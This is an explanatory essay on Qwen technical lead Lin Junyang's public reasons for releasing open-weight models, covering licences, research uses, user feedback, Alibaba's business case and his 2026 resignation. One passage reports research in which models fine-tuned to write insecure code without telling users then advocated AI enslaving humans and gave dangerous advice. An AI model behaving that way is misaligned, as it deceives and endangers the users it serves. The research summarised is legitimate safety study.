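# Lin Junyang's public case for open-weight AI models

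## Lin Junyang, Qwen and open-weight release

Lin Junyang (林俊旸), also known as Justin Lin, is a Chinese AI researcher. Until March 2026 he was technical lead of Qwen, a family of large language models (programs that read and write text) developed by Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. Alibaba lets anyone download most Qwen models for free. Lin became the team's best-known voice abroad, and between 2023 and January 2026 he gave reasons for that policy in posts on X, on podcasts and at conferences.

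Lin was born in 1993. According to Huxiu's profile *上海抢走林俊旸* (roughly, "Shanghai snatches Lin Junyang", 2026), he took a first degree in English while also studying Japanese, Russian, German and French, then a master's in linguistics at Peking University, where he worked on natural language processing. He joined Alibaba's research institute, Damo Academy, in 2019 as an algorithm engineer. Alibaba set up its Tongyi Lab in late 2022 to build large models, and Lin became the technical lead. He later became the youngest Alibaba employee ever to reach P10, one of the company's highest technical ranks. On 4 March 2026 he resigned with a post on X, which Caixin's *In Profile* (2026) quoted: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen." Accounts of his reasons differ.

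Five months later Lin announced a company in Shanghai, Pragmatik Labs. It works on AI agents, systems that carry out extended tasks by themselves, in software and in the physical world. China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026) lists its first backers as the venture firms Gaorong Ventures and HSG, with support from the Shanghai Future Industry Fund and Tencent, an internet company that competes with Alibaba. That round valued the company at $2 billion. TechNode's *Ex-Qwen chief’s Pragmatik Labs raises funding at $5 billion valuation* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the valuation had reached $5 billion by November. Lin made his case for releasing Qwen before he started the company, while he was an Alibaba employee.

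### What a download allows that an API does not

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and a comparatively short program then uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. The "7B" in Qwen-7B means seven billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common format for released models, they take up about 14 gigabytes, which a well-equipped home computer can hold.

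With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers can only send text and get text back through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer usually doesn't release the training data or full training code.

The most immediate difference is privacy. Someone with the weights can run the model on a machine they control, so a hospital, for example, could summarise patient notes without sending them to Alibaba or anyone else. Qwen's page for its Qwen3 models gives instructions for running them on an ordinary processor or a graphics card, using free programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama.

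The same page recommends several tools for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data to change what it does. Some API providers also sell fine-tuning, but customers have to hand over their training examples and normally never receive the altered weights. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model has a copy of the result, which developers call a derivative model, and can publish it if the licence permits.

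With access to a model's weights, researchers can also record the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs, look for the ones behind a particular behaviour, and change them to see whether the behaviour changes. They can't do this through an API that returns only text.

A saved copy of an open-weight model also stays the same, whereas the provider of a closed model can alter or retire it, and customers have to adapt. Saving the file matters because even download services change which version a name refers to. Qwen noted that by August 2025 one of Ollama's standard names for a Qwen3 model pointed to a version from July rather than the one from April. Anyone who had kept the April weights could go on using them, and Alibaba cannot recall a copy that someone else holds.

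Large open-weight models are still expensive to run. Qwen3-235B-A22B, for example, is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each fragment of text. As the name indicates, it uses 22 billion out of 235 billion. That saves computation, but the machine normally still needs enough memory for all 235 billion, or about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. Quantisation, which stores each number less precisely, can cut this to roughly a quarter with some loss of quality, but that is still far more than a home computer has. Most people will therefore still rent access to the biggest open-weight models, but they will have a choice of companies to rent from.

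### What Qwen withheld, and what Lin means by "open source"

Qwen published its weights but withheld most of what went into making them. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models assessed the public documents on Qwen3 in its *Alibaba Transparency Report*, giving one point or none on each of a long list of disclosure questions. Alibaba earned points for stating how much data it used (36 trillion tokens, or word fragments), describing five stages of training, and saying which of its older models had generated synthetic data. It earned none for training code. It also did not name the public datasets it used, give any outside party access to the data, or describe the data well enough for someone else to reassemble it. Nor did it disclose the computing power, hardware or cost.

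The same was true of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba built on Qwen2.5 and released in March 2025. In the European Open Source AI Index's entry on the model, assessors found freely available weights, undocumented training data, and only "sparse source code" with some examples for fine-tuning.

Outsiders can run and adapt Qwen, but they cannot rebuild it or check what it learned from. The term "open source" therefore fits badly, because anyone with the source code of ordinary software can rebuild the program. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI, and Stanford CRFM took its question about reassembling the data from that definition. To pass, a developer has to list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and say where to get it. Qwen3 failed that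 question, so it does not meet the definition, however permissive the licence on its weights.

Alibaba has used the term "open-source" loosely. In its September 2024 announcement of Qwen2.5, Alibaba Cloud called the same models "open-weight" in one sentence and "open-source" in another. *Alibaba’s Open-Source AI Journey*, published on the company's news site Alizila, said that one benefit of open source is that researchers can "inspect code and training data", but they cannot inspect Qwen's training data.

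Lin also used the term "open source", but he described the releases more accurately. On 10 January 2026 he spoke at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu. In the translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he said his team had been "doing open source" since 3 August 2023. He then said the team's public repository held "basically just some scripts that people can look at directly" and a lot of models, which is a fair description of open-weight release. Unless Lin says otherwise, his "open source" is best read as meaning that the team published the weights. Evidence about the benefits of fully open projects, which also share their data, therefore does not automatically support his case.

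### Releases and licences

The licences complicate the phrase further. Lin's starting date, 3 August 2023, is that of Qwen-7B, which came out under Alibaba's own Tongyi Qianwen licence (Tongyi Qianwen is Qwen's Chinese name). The copy of the licence in ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences, has the same date (*Tongyi Qianwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*). TechNode's *Alibaba open sources two large models with 7 billion parameters* (2023) reported that businesses could use the model freely only if they had fewer than 100 million monthly users, a cap that standard open-source licences do not contain. Most developers download models from the American site Hugging Face. There, the account JustinLin610, a handle Lin also uses on X, added the licence label to Qwen-7B's page in the edit *Update README.md*, so he would have known the terms.

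Later releases mostly moved to Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that allows use, modification and sale, including commercial use.

| Date | Release | Sizes | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2023 | Qwen-7B | 7B | Tongyi Qianwen licence, with the 100-million-user cap |
| 30 November 2023 | Qwen-72B, Qwen-1.8B | 72B, 1.8B | 72B: Tongyi Qianwen licence; 1.8B: research licence |
| 5 February 2024 | Qwen1.5 | 0.5B to 72B | Varies by size; 7B: Tongyi Qianwen licence; 1.8B: research licence |
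| 6 June 2024 | Qwen2 | 0.5B to 72B | 72B: Tongyi Qianwen licence; smaller sizes: Apache 2.0 |
| 19 September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | Apache 2.0, except 3B (Qwen Research License) and 72B (Qwen License) |
| 29 April 2025 | Qwen3 | 0.6B to 235B, eight models | Apache 2.0 |
| 16 February to 2 March 2026 | Qwen3.5 | 0.8B to 397B, eight models | Apache 2.0 for the 397B model |

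Alizila puts the 72B and 1.8B models in December 2023, but Qwen's original project page dates them to 30 November. Qwen added the 72B's licence label in another edit, titled *Update README.md*. For Qwen1.5, the team's pages show different terms for different sizes. Qwen lists the 7B under the Tongyi Qianwen licence, while an edit titled *update readme* moved the 1.8B to the research licence. In that research licence, Alibaba Cloud defines non-commercial use as "for research or evaluation purposes only", so a start-up could not build a product on the 1.8B model.

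According to Qwen's own announcement, the largest Qwen2.5 model and one of the smallest were exceptions to the series' Apache 2.0 licensing. With Qwen3, the team put all its open-weight models under Apache 2.0. For Qwen3.5, SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5* reports that the repository of the 397B model, the first and largest of the series, contains the Apache license text. Qwen released the last four small Qwen3.5 models on 2 March 2026, two days before Lin's resignation post.

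On paper, the licence terms grew more generous under Lin. In 2026 he described the period as one of unbroken open source, but it began with a capped commercial licence and a research-only one. The table also omits Alibaba's largest models, the Max series, because they stayed closed during his time there.

### The record of his views

Lin made his case in short posts on X, often a sentence or two, on the podcasts ThursdAI, a weekly show about AI news, and Emergent Behavior, and in conference talks, including one at the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2025. He never set it out in one long essay. The organiser's profile of him, AI Engineer's *Junyang Lin*, written after he left Alibaba, credits him with having "championed downloadable weights", several model sizes and permissive licensing. His AGI-Next appearance, a talk followed by a panel discussion, is one of the fuller statements in his own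 words.

Lin made all of these statements as an employee. When the moderator of the AGI-Next panel asked him where Qwen was heading as a business, he began, "In theory, I can't comment directly on company strategy," and then spoke about the market in general terms (translated in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*). An employee in that position will tend to give reasons his employer is happy to hear, and Lin's silence about revenue or internal disputes is weak evidence that they did not matter.

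It is also unclear whether Lin shaped the policy or mainly carried it out and explained it. A digest attached to Caixin's profile cites insiders who said that Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, defined the open-source strategy. The digest is AI-generated and misdates Lin's resignation in two different ways, so it is weak evidence on its own. But it is consistent with an August 2023 TechNode report, in which Zhou explained the release of Qwen-7B as a way to let more developers benefit from generative AI. Lin's reasons can be good whoever set the policy, but they are not necessarily Alibaba's.

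The Qwen3 technical report lists 60 authors in alphabetical order, including Lin and Zhou, so its statements cannot be attributed to either man individually.

Another difficulty is that Lin, speaking at AGI-Next, was looking back over almost two and a half years. His date for the first release matches the licence, but there is no similar check on his account of motives, such as the story that a junior colleague talked him into releasing a small model so that students could run experiments. That account may well be accurate, but it is a recollection from 2026 and should not be treated as a statement from 2023.

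Lin spoke Chinese at AGI-Next, and the two English versions were edited differently. ChinaTalk worked from a transcript published by a Chinese tech account and cut the discussion to about half its length. Geopolitechs left out Lin's talk and translated the panel into smoother and apparently more condensed English. The versions differ in places on what he said, and only the Chinese original could show which is right. In ChinaTalk's version, he credits people at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with a way of talking about "research" that he liked, and says that researchers can act as product managers. In the Geopolitechs version, he credits Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, and the phrase is "researcher is product".

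That slip does little harm. The gaps matter more, because two of the passages most relevant to open release each appear in only one of these translations. ChinaTalk's has Lin's explanation of how the team came to publish its models. The Geopolitechs version has his remark that he worries more about what AI agents do than about what models say, as well as his refusal to discuss strategy. Where the translations overlap, they often agree closely. In both, Lin estimates that American computing power exceeds China's by one to two orders of magnitude and puts the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within three to five years at 20 percent, so those statements are safe to quote. Where there is only one translation, the gist is probably reliable, but the exact English wording is the translator's.

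## His reasons for releasing the weights, 2023 to January 2026

Lin told the AGI-Next audience in January 2026 that people often asked him why his team released its models. In ChinaTalk's translation, he answered that much of it had happened "through chance and circumstance", then explained himself mostly through stories. They were about students who couldn't afford to experiment on a larger model, phone makers who wanted a model of a particular size, friends in Pakistan who wanted Urdu support, and developers who found a fault in an image editor that his own team had missed. These stories contain most of his case for open weights, though he had made parts of it in earlier appearances with a different emphasis.

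### How his case developed

On its project page in 2023, the Qwen team asked users to report problems and to send in their own code changes "with no hesitation", and pointed them to chat groups on Discord and WeChat. The page was the team's statement and not Lin's, but it shows that the feedback argument dates back to at least 2023.

His podcast appearances in 2024 were mostly about launches. In February he joined ThursdAI to present Qwen1.5. According to the show notes (ThursdAI, *Google Gemini Ultra is here, Qwen 1.5 with Junyang*, 2024), he explained how the team had chosen the six sizes, two of which (0.5B and 4B) were new. The models worked from the start with Ollama and a similar program, LM Studio, and the show's host says he helped to arrange this. Lin also mentioned Smaug, a derivative of the older Qwen-72B made by the company Abacus, which had just become the first model to average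 80 on Hugging Face's leaderboard.

The Qwen team involved outside developers before it launched Qwen2 in June 2024. ThursdAI's host wrote on X that the team had contacted Eric Hartford and two other independent developers, and that a version fine-tuned outside Alibaba came out alongside the official ones. As far as the host could remember, no leading open model had done that before. ThursdAI's *Qwen2 Beats Llama-3!* (2024) quotes Lin's reaction: "I don't know how they did that." ThursdAI's notes are the host's summaries, so they may leave out reasons Lin gave in passing.

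He was more direct in *The Future of Qwen* (2025), his June talk at the AI Engineer World's Fair. "We love open sourcing because open sourcing really helps us quite a lot," he said. He said developers' feedback helped the team improve the models, and contact with them made the team happier and more eager to build new ones. The team released many sizes because it believed each would find a lot of users, and it used Apache 2.0 where it could so that businesses would not have to ask permission. The transcript is the better source for quotations. The accompanying article, AI Engineer's *The Future of Qwen* (2025), describes a "feedback loop" in which users report what fails and help guide improvements. This is a reasonable gloss, but Lin didn't use the phrase and his remark was vaguer.

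By January 2026 he was describing a much larger aim, which was to help all of humanity. He said there was a long way to go, because Qwen didn't yet cover African languages, for which data was hard to collect, and many people in Africa still used basic phones. If helping everyone wasn't the goal, he said, it might be better not to do the work at all. Alibaba talks in a similar way, with Alizila presenting open source as part of the company's mission to "level the playing field for the little guys", meaning small businesses and entrepreneurs.

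The reasons he gave changed partly because the occasions differed. Questions about model sizes are likely on a launch-day podcast, while a keynote looking back over two and a half years is a natural place to talk about purpose. His practical reasons, which can be tested, stayed fairly stable.

### Students and researchers

The Qwen team used Qwen-1.8B internally to try out ideas because it lacked the resources to run every experiment on a 7B model. When a junior colleague suggested releasing it, Lin didn't see why, because he considered the model "almost unusable". The colleague replied that many master's and doctoral students lacked the computing power to experiment on the 7B model, and that the 1.8B would finally let a lot of them graduate on time. In 2026 Lin called helping these students a really good original motivation.

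The documents from 2023 are consistent with this recollection but don't confirm that the conversation took place. On the model's download page, *Qwen-1.8B-Chat*, Alibaba Cloud opens the weights to researchers and asks businesses to contact it. Qwen found that fine-tuning with a memory-saving method required at least 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory for the 1.8B model and 11.5 for the 7B, so an ordinary gaming computer could fine-tune the smaller one. The smaller model was clearly weaker, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its chat version got 33.7 percent right, compared with 50.3 percent for the 7B. A student could still use it to learn something about how training changes a model.

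At least some of the publicity did not mention students, though. Salmon (2023), in *Alibaba Cloud open-sources two large language models for AI community*, reported that Alibaba offered the 1.8B as a light, cheap model that could run "on the edge", meaning on phones and other devices outside a data centre. Alibaba may have had both uses in mind, or the colleague's reason may have persuaded Lin while others at the company had other reasons.

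Whatever the original motive, researchers came to rely on Qwen. *Spurious Rewards* (2025), by Shao, Li, Xin and colleagues, is a good example of what they could do with it. The paper examines a common way of improving a model's reasoning, in which the model attempts many mathematics problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. The researchers replaced the correct rewards with random ones in one version and with rewards for wrong answers in another.

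Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition-style problems, still rose by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 24.1 points with rewards for wrong answers, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random and wrong rewards mostly failed to improve Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2. The researchers traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math's existing tendency to work through problems by writing code that it never ran. Responses containing such code were more often correct, and training raised their share from 65 percent to over 90 percent, even when the rewards carried no information.

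The experiment supports Lin's case in that it needed open weights. The researchers had to control the training themselves and repeat it on several model families. The experiment also shows the risk of a field relying on one family. Many groups had been testing new training methods only on Qwen, and some of the gains they reported may have come from Qwen's peculiarities rather than the methods. Shao and colleagues recommended checking results on other models too.

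In another 2025 paper, *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, and the model completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 3.8 percent of the time. Qwen's rate fell to zero on a test published after Qwen2.5's release. The obvious explanation is that its training data included MATH-500 questions. Outsiders could use the weights to find strong signs of this, but they could not check the training data because Alibaba had not released it.

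For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. Some, for example, said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a closed model, gave such answers to a selected set of questions about 20 percent of the time. The researchers also tried two Qwen and two Mistral models, of which Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect most clearly.

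This is weaker support for Lin than it might seem, because the most striking result came from GPT-4o, which customers could pay OpenAI to fine-tune through its API. Open weights mattered more for the follow-up work. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in models as small as 0.5B parameters, where the earlier work had needed 32B. They also produced it by training a very small set of added weights, which makes it much easier to look for the cause inside the model. A student can run experiments on a 0.5B model at home, which is close to what Lin's colleague had in mind, and Qwen was one of the few families to offer a good model of that size.

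Researchers could have used Llama, Mistral or OLMo for some of this work, and OLMo's developers also publish their training data. Qwen's particular contribution was a wide range of sizes, with fairly strong models at each, which let researchers see whether an effect held in larger models.

### What users asked for

After the 1.8B model came out, phone manufacturers told the team it was too small and the 7B too big. They wanted something between 3B and 4B. Lin said this was easy to do, and that requests like it explain why Qwen has so many variants.

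The releases match his account reasonably well. Qwen1.5 included a 4B model in February 2024, and that September Qwen announced 3B, 14B and 32B models as extra sizes in Qwen2.5. In his June 2025 talk, Lin recommended the 4B version of Qwen3 for mobile devices and the 32B for running locally and for experiments with reinforcement learning (training by reward). Simon Willison, a software developer who tests new models on his own machines, was pleased with Qwen3's range of sizes. In *Qwen 3 offers a case study in how to effectively release a model* (2025), he expected the two smallest to run well on an iPhone and the 32B to fit on his laptop with room for other programs.

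A phone maker needs the weights to run the model on its phones, but Alibaba could have supplied them under a private contract instead of publishing them. The 3B version of Qwen2.5 came close to that arrangement, because its research licence would have required a manufacturer to negotiate with Alibaba before selling phones with it. So the phone makers' request explains why Alibaba made these sizes, but not why anyone else should be able to download them.

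Lin's argument about languages is better. He said that in 2023 the team thought Chinese and English would be enough. When he then asked some Korean friends who were working on a model called Solar why they had not used Qwen, they said it didn't understand any Korean. "I felt really hurt," he recalled. He found the problem simple to fix. Friends in Pakistan also kept asking for Urdu, saying they had no large model they could use.

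The Korean company Upstage had built Solar by enlarging Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model. Its developers were choosing weights to build on. A company that offers only an API can't be considered for that, and it won't learn why developers chose another model. Upstage could in principle have added Korean to Qwen itself, and in 2023 Alibaba Cloud advertised that Qwen's large vocabulary of word fragments made it easier for users to strengthen particular languages. But adding it would have taken data and computing power, and starting from a different model was less work.

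Qwen did widen its language coverage. The 2023 models focused on Chinese and English. Qwen2 added training in 27 more languages in June 2024, including Korean and Urdu, and Qwen3 reached 119 languages and dialects in April 2025. At the AI Engineer event, Lin said that people who relied on open-weight models had been especially badly served because those models handled few languages well. Alibaba could have added the same languages to a closed model, but open weights matter to people who want to adapt a model to local use or who can't depend on a foreign company's service. The number of supported languages is also weak evidence of how good the model is in each of them.

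### Complaints and corrections

Lin's main example of useful feedback came from image editing. When a user asked a Qwen model to remove the person on the right of a photograph, the model did so but also shifted the rest of the picture slightly, so the edited version no longer lined up with the original. This is a serious fault for professional photo editors. Lin said that his team would never have thought of the problem if the open-source community had not told them, and that fixing it was the key focus of the next version, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Qwen's page for that version lists the reduction of "image drift" first among its improvements.

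The story is believable, but someone using the model through an API could have noticed the fault from the two pictures and made the same complaint. The 2511 page contains a better example, which Lin does not mention in the translated keynote. Outsiders had made LoRAs for the earlier model. A LoRA is a small set of extra weights that teaches a model one skill, such as changing the lighting in a picture. The team built several popular ones into the new version. People could make these LoRAs because they had the weights, so here Alibaba received finished improvements as well as complaints.

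A larger reversal in 2025 is harder to interpret. Qwen3, released that April, had a thinking mode, which worked through a problem at length before answering, and a non-thinking mode, which replied almost at once. Users could switch between the two within a single model. In June Lin called this hybrid design Qwen3's most important feature and showed how users could cap the amount of thinking. On AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, the model's score rose from just over 40 with a very small thinking allowance to more than 80 with 32,000 tokens.

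Within two months the team had dropped the hybrid design. Qwen's release log lists a non-thinking version of the largest model on 21 July and a separate thinking version on 25 July. The 30B models followed on 30 and 31 July. Willison noted at the time that this was a change from the earlier Qwen3 models. Announcing the first of the new models on X, the Qwen team said it had decided to stop using the hybrid mode after talking with the community, and that training the two kinds separately would give the best quality.

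Lin returned to the subject in an essay published on 26 March 2026, after he had left Alibaba. According to TMTPost's summary (2026), he discussed how hard it had been to merge the two modes, and the later versions came out separately because many customers doing work in bulk still wanted a cheap, easily controlled model that simply followed instructions. A company that sorts a million customer emails, for example, does not want to pay for long reasoning about each one.

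Those customers could have said this as API users. They would have seen the cost and quality of the answers, and they had a commercial reason to complain. People who had downloaded the model probably added to the pressure, and they could run their own comparisons without paying Alibaba for each one, but nothing in either explanation required access to the weights. The episode is good evidence that the team listened and changed its mind quickly, but rather weak evidence for open release.

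Lin could reply that free weights attract far more users, including students and hobbyists who would never have become customers, and that these users find problems where the company would not look. This is plausible, but a free chat service also attracts many users, and Alibaba had one. Only a narrower kind of feedback requires open weights, namely reports from people who retrain the model or run it on unusual hardware, and working improvements such as the LoRAs.

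### The ecosystem, and how to count it

The work with Ollama, LM Studio and outside fine-tuners in 2024 points to another benefit. More people try a model if popular tools support it on release day. Some of them publish derivatives, which gives toolmakers a reason to support the next version. In June 2025 Lin said that Qwen had become popular enough over two years for most of the relevant outside software and API platforms to support it. The team helped by publishing quantised copies in several formats, including one for Apple computers, so users did not have to compress the models themselves.

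ChinAI's *Alibaba Qwen2.5, the world's No. 1 open source model?* relayed a report that strong Chinese developers, such as ModelBest, were also deploying models based on Qwen. Building on Qwen saves a company most of the cost of training from scratch, and the company may then find it easier to stay with Qwen for its next model.

Reported downloads grew fast. In December 2023, Salmon reported that Qwen's two vision models had been downloaded over 1.5 million times since August. Alibaba put downloads of all Qwen models at more than 40 million in September 2024 and more than 600 million a year later, when it also counted over 170,000 derivative models. These are the company's own totals, and the later ones include many more models.

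Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so an automated system that fetches the same model every night adds to the total every night, but a company that downloads the weights once and serves a million people from its own copy may add only one. Download counts also don't record whether someone used a model for a year or deleted it after an hour.

The count of derivatives has different problems. It includes quantised copies, which somebody has compressed without further training. Hugging Face lists 12 models derived from Alibaba Cloud's 1.8B chat model, of which five are quantised copies, six are adapters (add-ons like the LoRAs) and one is a full fine-tune. Many other derivatives on the site are experiments that few people ever use. The count also misses some of the most valuable derivatives, because a company that fine-tunes Qwen on its own data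 will usually keep the result private.

The totals show that very many people found Qwen worth trying and that a good number altered it, but not how much of that work was used to improve Qwen. A handful of traceable cases, such as the LoRAs in the 2511 version, are better evidence of such improvements than 600 million downloads.

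## Competition, revenue and the models Alibaba kept closed

Most of the benefits Lin described go to users or make the model better, but Alibaba also has to pay for training and has competitors. The business case for giving weights away is roughly that developers try a model because it is free, and some build products on it. As those products grow, the developers need more computing power and buy some of it from Alibaba Cloud. The model's reputation also helps Alibaba win large customers and hire researchers. The income pays for the next model, which attracts more developers.

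### Zhou Jingren's argument

Zhou Jingren, who ran the lab that Lin's team belonged to, gave the fullest statement of this case to the Chinese technology publication LatePost in April 2025. Pandaily published an English translation, *The Mind Behind Qwen3*. LatePost called Zhou the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open models, which is further evidence that the policy was not Lin's alone.

Zhou gave two reasons for open release. The first was that models were becoming a basic input for businesses, and free release would spread them faster. The second was that open release drove technical progress, because outside developers contributed improvements and companies could try a free model "without hesitation" and report back. He tied this to the cloud business, saying customers want a strong model, low cost and computing capacity that grows when they need it, all at once.

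He also thought withholding weights was the riskier choice. Open technology at least catches up with closed technology, he said, and often overtakes it, as Android and the data-processing program Spark had done. On this view, a company that keeps its model closed will lose its lead anyway, without having gained a following. But Google makes its money from Android through advertising and app sales, so that example shows only that free software can succeed when its owner earns money elsewhere. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) quoted Jia Yangqing, a former Alibaba executive now at Nvidia, who gave the less encouraging example of RethinkDB, an admired open-source database that shut down in 2016.

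When LatePost asked what would happen if Alibaba lost the chance to sell closed models because it released open ones, Zhou replied that executives had not argued heatedly about it, and cited the company's mission of making business easier. He didn't estimate how much revenue was at stake.

LatePost warned in its introduction to the interview that open release loses much of its meaning unless the model ranks first. This was LatePost's own comment, and it added that Zhou played down the pressure. Zhou came closest to this view when he said that released models have to be strong enough, because otherwise nothing else will help. His condition is more believable, because a model can be second overall and still be the best one that fits on a phone.

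Strength matters so much because developers can easily switch to another model. LatePost asked Zhou about reports that more than 20 percent of Qwen's developers had switched to DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, after that company released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. In Pandaily's translation, he replied that Alibaba had not observed "significant migration", but accepted that developers try different models and that no company can keep developers to itself.

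### What Lin said about competition

Lin said much less about strategy. In an early WeChat post, probably from April 2024, he wrote that Alibaba could have been "more aggressive" about open source over the previous year. Cao reported the post in *Alibaba strengthens commitment to open-source development of AI models* for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. The summary above the article presents the phrase as a plan for the future. Either way, Lin favoured releasing more, but the reason he gave was feedback from the community, not market share.

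He came closer to making the business case at AGI-Next, where he said, in ChinaTalk's translation, that Alibaba Cloud backed the team and that much of the team's work was closely related to the cloud's customers. He also boasted a little that Qwen had once ranked second by usage on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many companies' models, though he thought the competition had since become too intense.

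The rivals he discussed there were mainly OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Geopolitechs, he admired how closely Anthropic worked with business customers and said that the heavy demand for AI coding at American API companies had not yet reached China. Anthropic sells closed models, so the company he held up as a commercial example had succeeded without the open-weight releases he recommended.

Lin doesn't seem to have explained publicly how free weights would help Qwen beat Llama or DeepSeek, or said that they helped it recruit. Tiezhen Wang, who until recently worked with Asian developers for Hugging Face, made both arguments in AI Proem's *China's open-source ecosytem and the future of AI bootstrapping*. He thought Qwen's team was among the first to understand the business value of open release, and that it had taken over most of Llama's following. He said researchers want public credit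 for their work, so a company that publishes nothing struggles to hire the best ones even at high salaries.

Wang's former employer depends on open models, but the point about hiring is plausible. The same credit makes researchers easier to poach. Hui Binyuan, who led Qwen's coding models, reportedly left for Meta in January 2026.

### The Max models

Alibaba did not apply Zhou's argument to its largest models. It launched Qwen2.5-Max in January 2025 and Qwen3-Max in September 2025 without releasing the weights of either. Lin promoted both models on X in those months while also making the case for open weights. He does not appear to have given a public reason for keeping the two models closed.

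Wang said that before DeepSeek's success, many companies believed in releasing a model that was "not that good" and keeping a better one private. He added that some companies release lesser models partly as a perk for their researchers. He was speaking generally, but Alibaba's releases fit the description.

Lin's position may have been consistent. Students, phone makers and people adapting a model to Urdu mostly need models that run on modest hardware, and Alibaba gave them those. His aim of helping all of humanity is harder to reconcile with selling the best model only through Alibaba's own services. Keeping a model closed also didn't guarantee it attention. LatePost noted that DeepSeek's freely downloadable R1 had overshadowed the launch of the closed Qwen2.5-Max.

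### Other companies can sell the same model

Alibaba had a commercial reason to hold the Max weights back. Once a company publishes weights under a permissive licence, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and charge for access. Other hosts pay only for chips, electricity and staff, so they can charge less than the developer, which also has to recover the cost of training. Wang compared this to open-source databases, where cloud companies sold the software as a service and its developers earned nothing from it.

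People inside Alibaba also worried that open release might be cutting into API sales, according to LatePost's account of Lin's departure, translated in Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* (2026).

Alibaba is better protected than a company that only makes models, because it can also earn money by hosting them. Alibaba Cloud offers DeepSeek's models, which DeepSeek paid to train, so Alibaba profits from other laboratories' openness, and its competitors profit from Qwen's. But releasing free models has not prevented competition. LatePost reported that Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, was competing aggressively with Alibaba Cloud while ByteDance kept its own models closed.

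The weakest part of the business case is the idea that developers who use the open models will become cloud customers. LatePost reports that Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, builds on Qwen models. Cursor can do that without renting anything from Alibaba. Download totals don't measure how many users later became paying customers.

### Tang Jie's objection and Lin's 20 percent

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said at AGI-Next that the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening", because most American models were closed. He said some people were excited by China's open releases and thought its models had overtaken America's. ChinaTalk reports him saying that Chinese laboratories were playing in open source to make themselves feel good. Geopolitechs quotes him more mildly as saying the gap "may not have narrowed". Tang's criticism also applied to Zhipu, which releases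 open weights too.

He argues that the strongest companies have mostly not competed to lead in open models, so Qwen could have more downloads and derivatives than any other model family and still be falling behind the best closed models. This is a good objection to treating popularity as proof of technical leadership, but it doesn't apply to Lin's practical reasons, since a student with one graphics card benefits from a free model whether or not OpenAI has a better one.

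Later results partly support Tang. In August 2026 Qwen published a comparison of Qwen3.8-Max with several American models. Of the 26 tests with results for both Qwen3.8-Max and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Fable 5 scored higher on 17, including DeepSWE, a software engineering test, where it scored 70.0 to Qwen's 56.6. Qwen scored higher on seven, including Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, and the other two were ties. The best closed model was therefore still ahead overall, but a single comparison can't show whether the gap was growing.

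When the moderator asked how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI within three to five years, Lin called it a dangerous question. Pressed for a number, he said 20 percent, which he considered very optimistic. Recode China AI later misreported this as "less than 20%".

His main reason, he said, was that American companies put a huge amount of computing power into research on the next generation of models, while delivery work used up the vast majority of Qwen's. He saw some hope in scarcity because it forces teams to design algorithms and infrastructure together, and he thought richer laboratories sometimes wasted their chips.

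His remark about delivery points to a problem with the business case. More customers bring in money, but they also use chips that researchers need, and Alibaba can't immediately buy more when supply is short. At a staff meeting after Lin resigned, Qwen employees asked why outside companies could buy Alibaba Cloud's computing power smoothly while Qwen went short. Zhou attributed this to historical reasons, according to a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that Geopolitechs translated. Open weights ease the shortage slightly, because people who run Qwen on their own machines use none of Alibaba's chips, but those people also pay Alibaba nothing.

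### Accounts of his resignation

Lin submitted his resignation on 3 March 2026, hours before his post on X, in which he gave no reason.

LatePost's sources connected Lin's departure to Tongyi Lab's plan to split the Qwen team into separate groups by training stage and model type, which would have left him managing less. He had argued for bringing those groups closer together. His team had also expanded into image, speech and robotics work that other Alibaba teams were doing. Some executives had called Qwen3.5 a "half-finished product".

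Alibaba executives gave a different account at the staff meeting. They said the company was expanding the team and giving it more resources, and that internal politics had nothing to do with the changes. They admitted they had communicated the changes badly.

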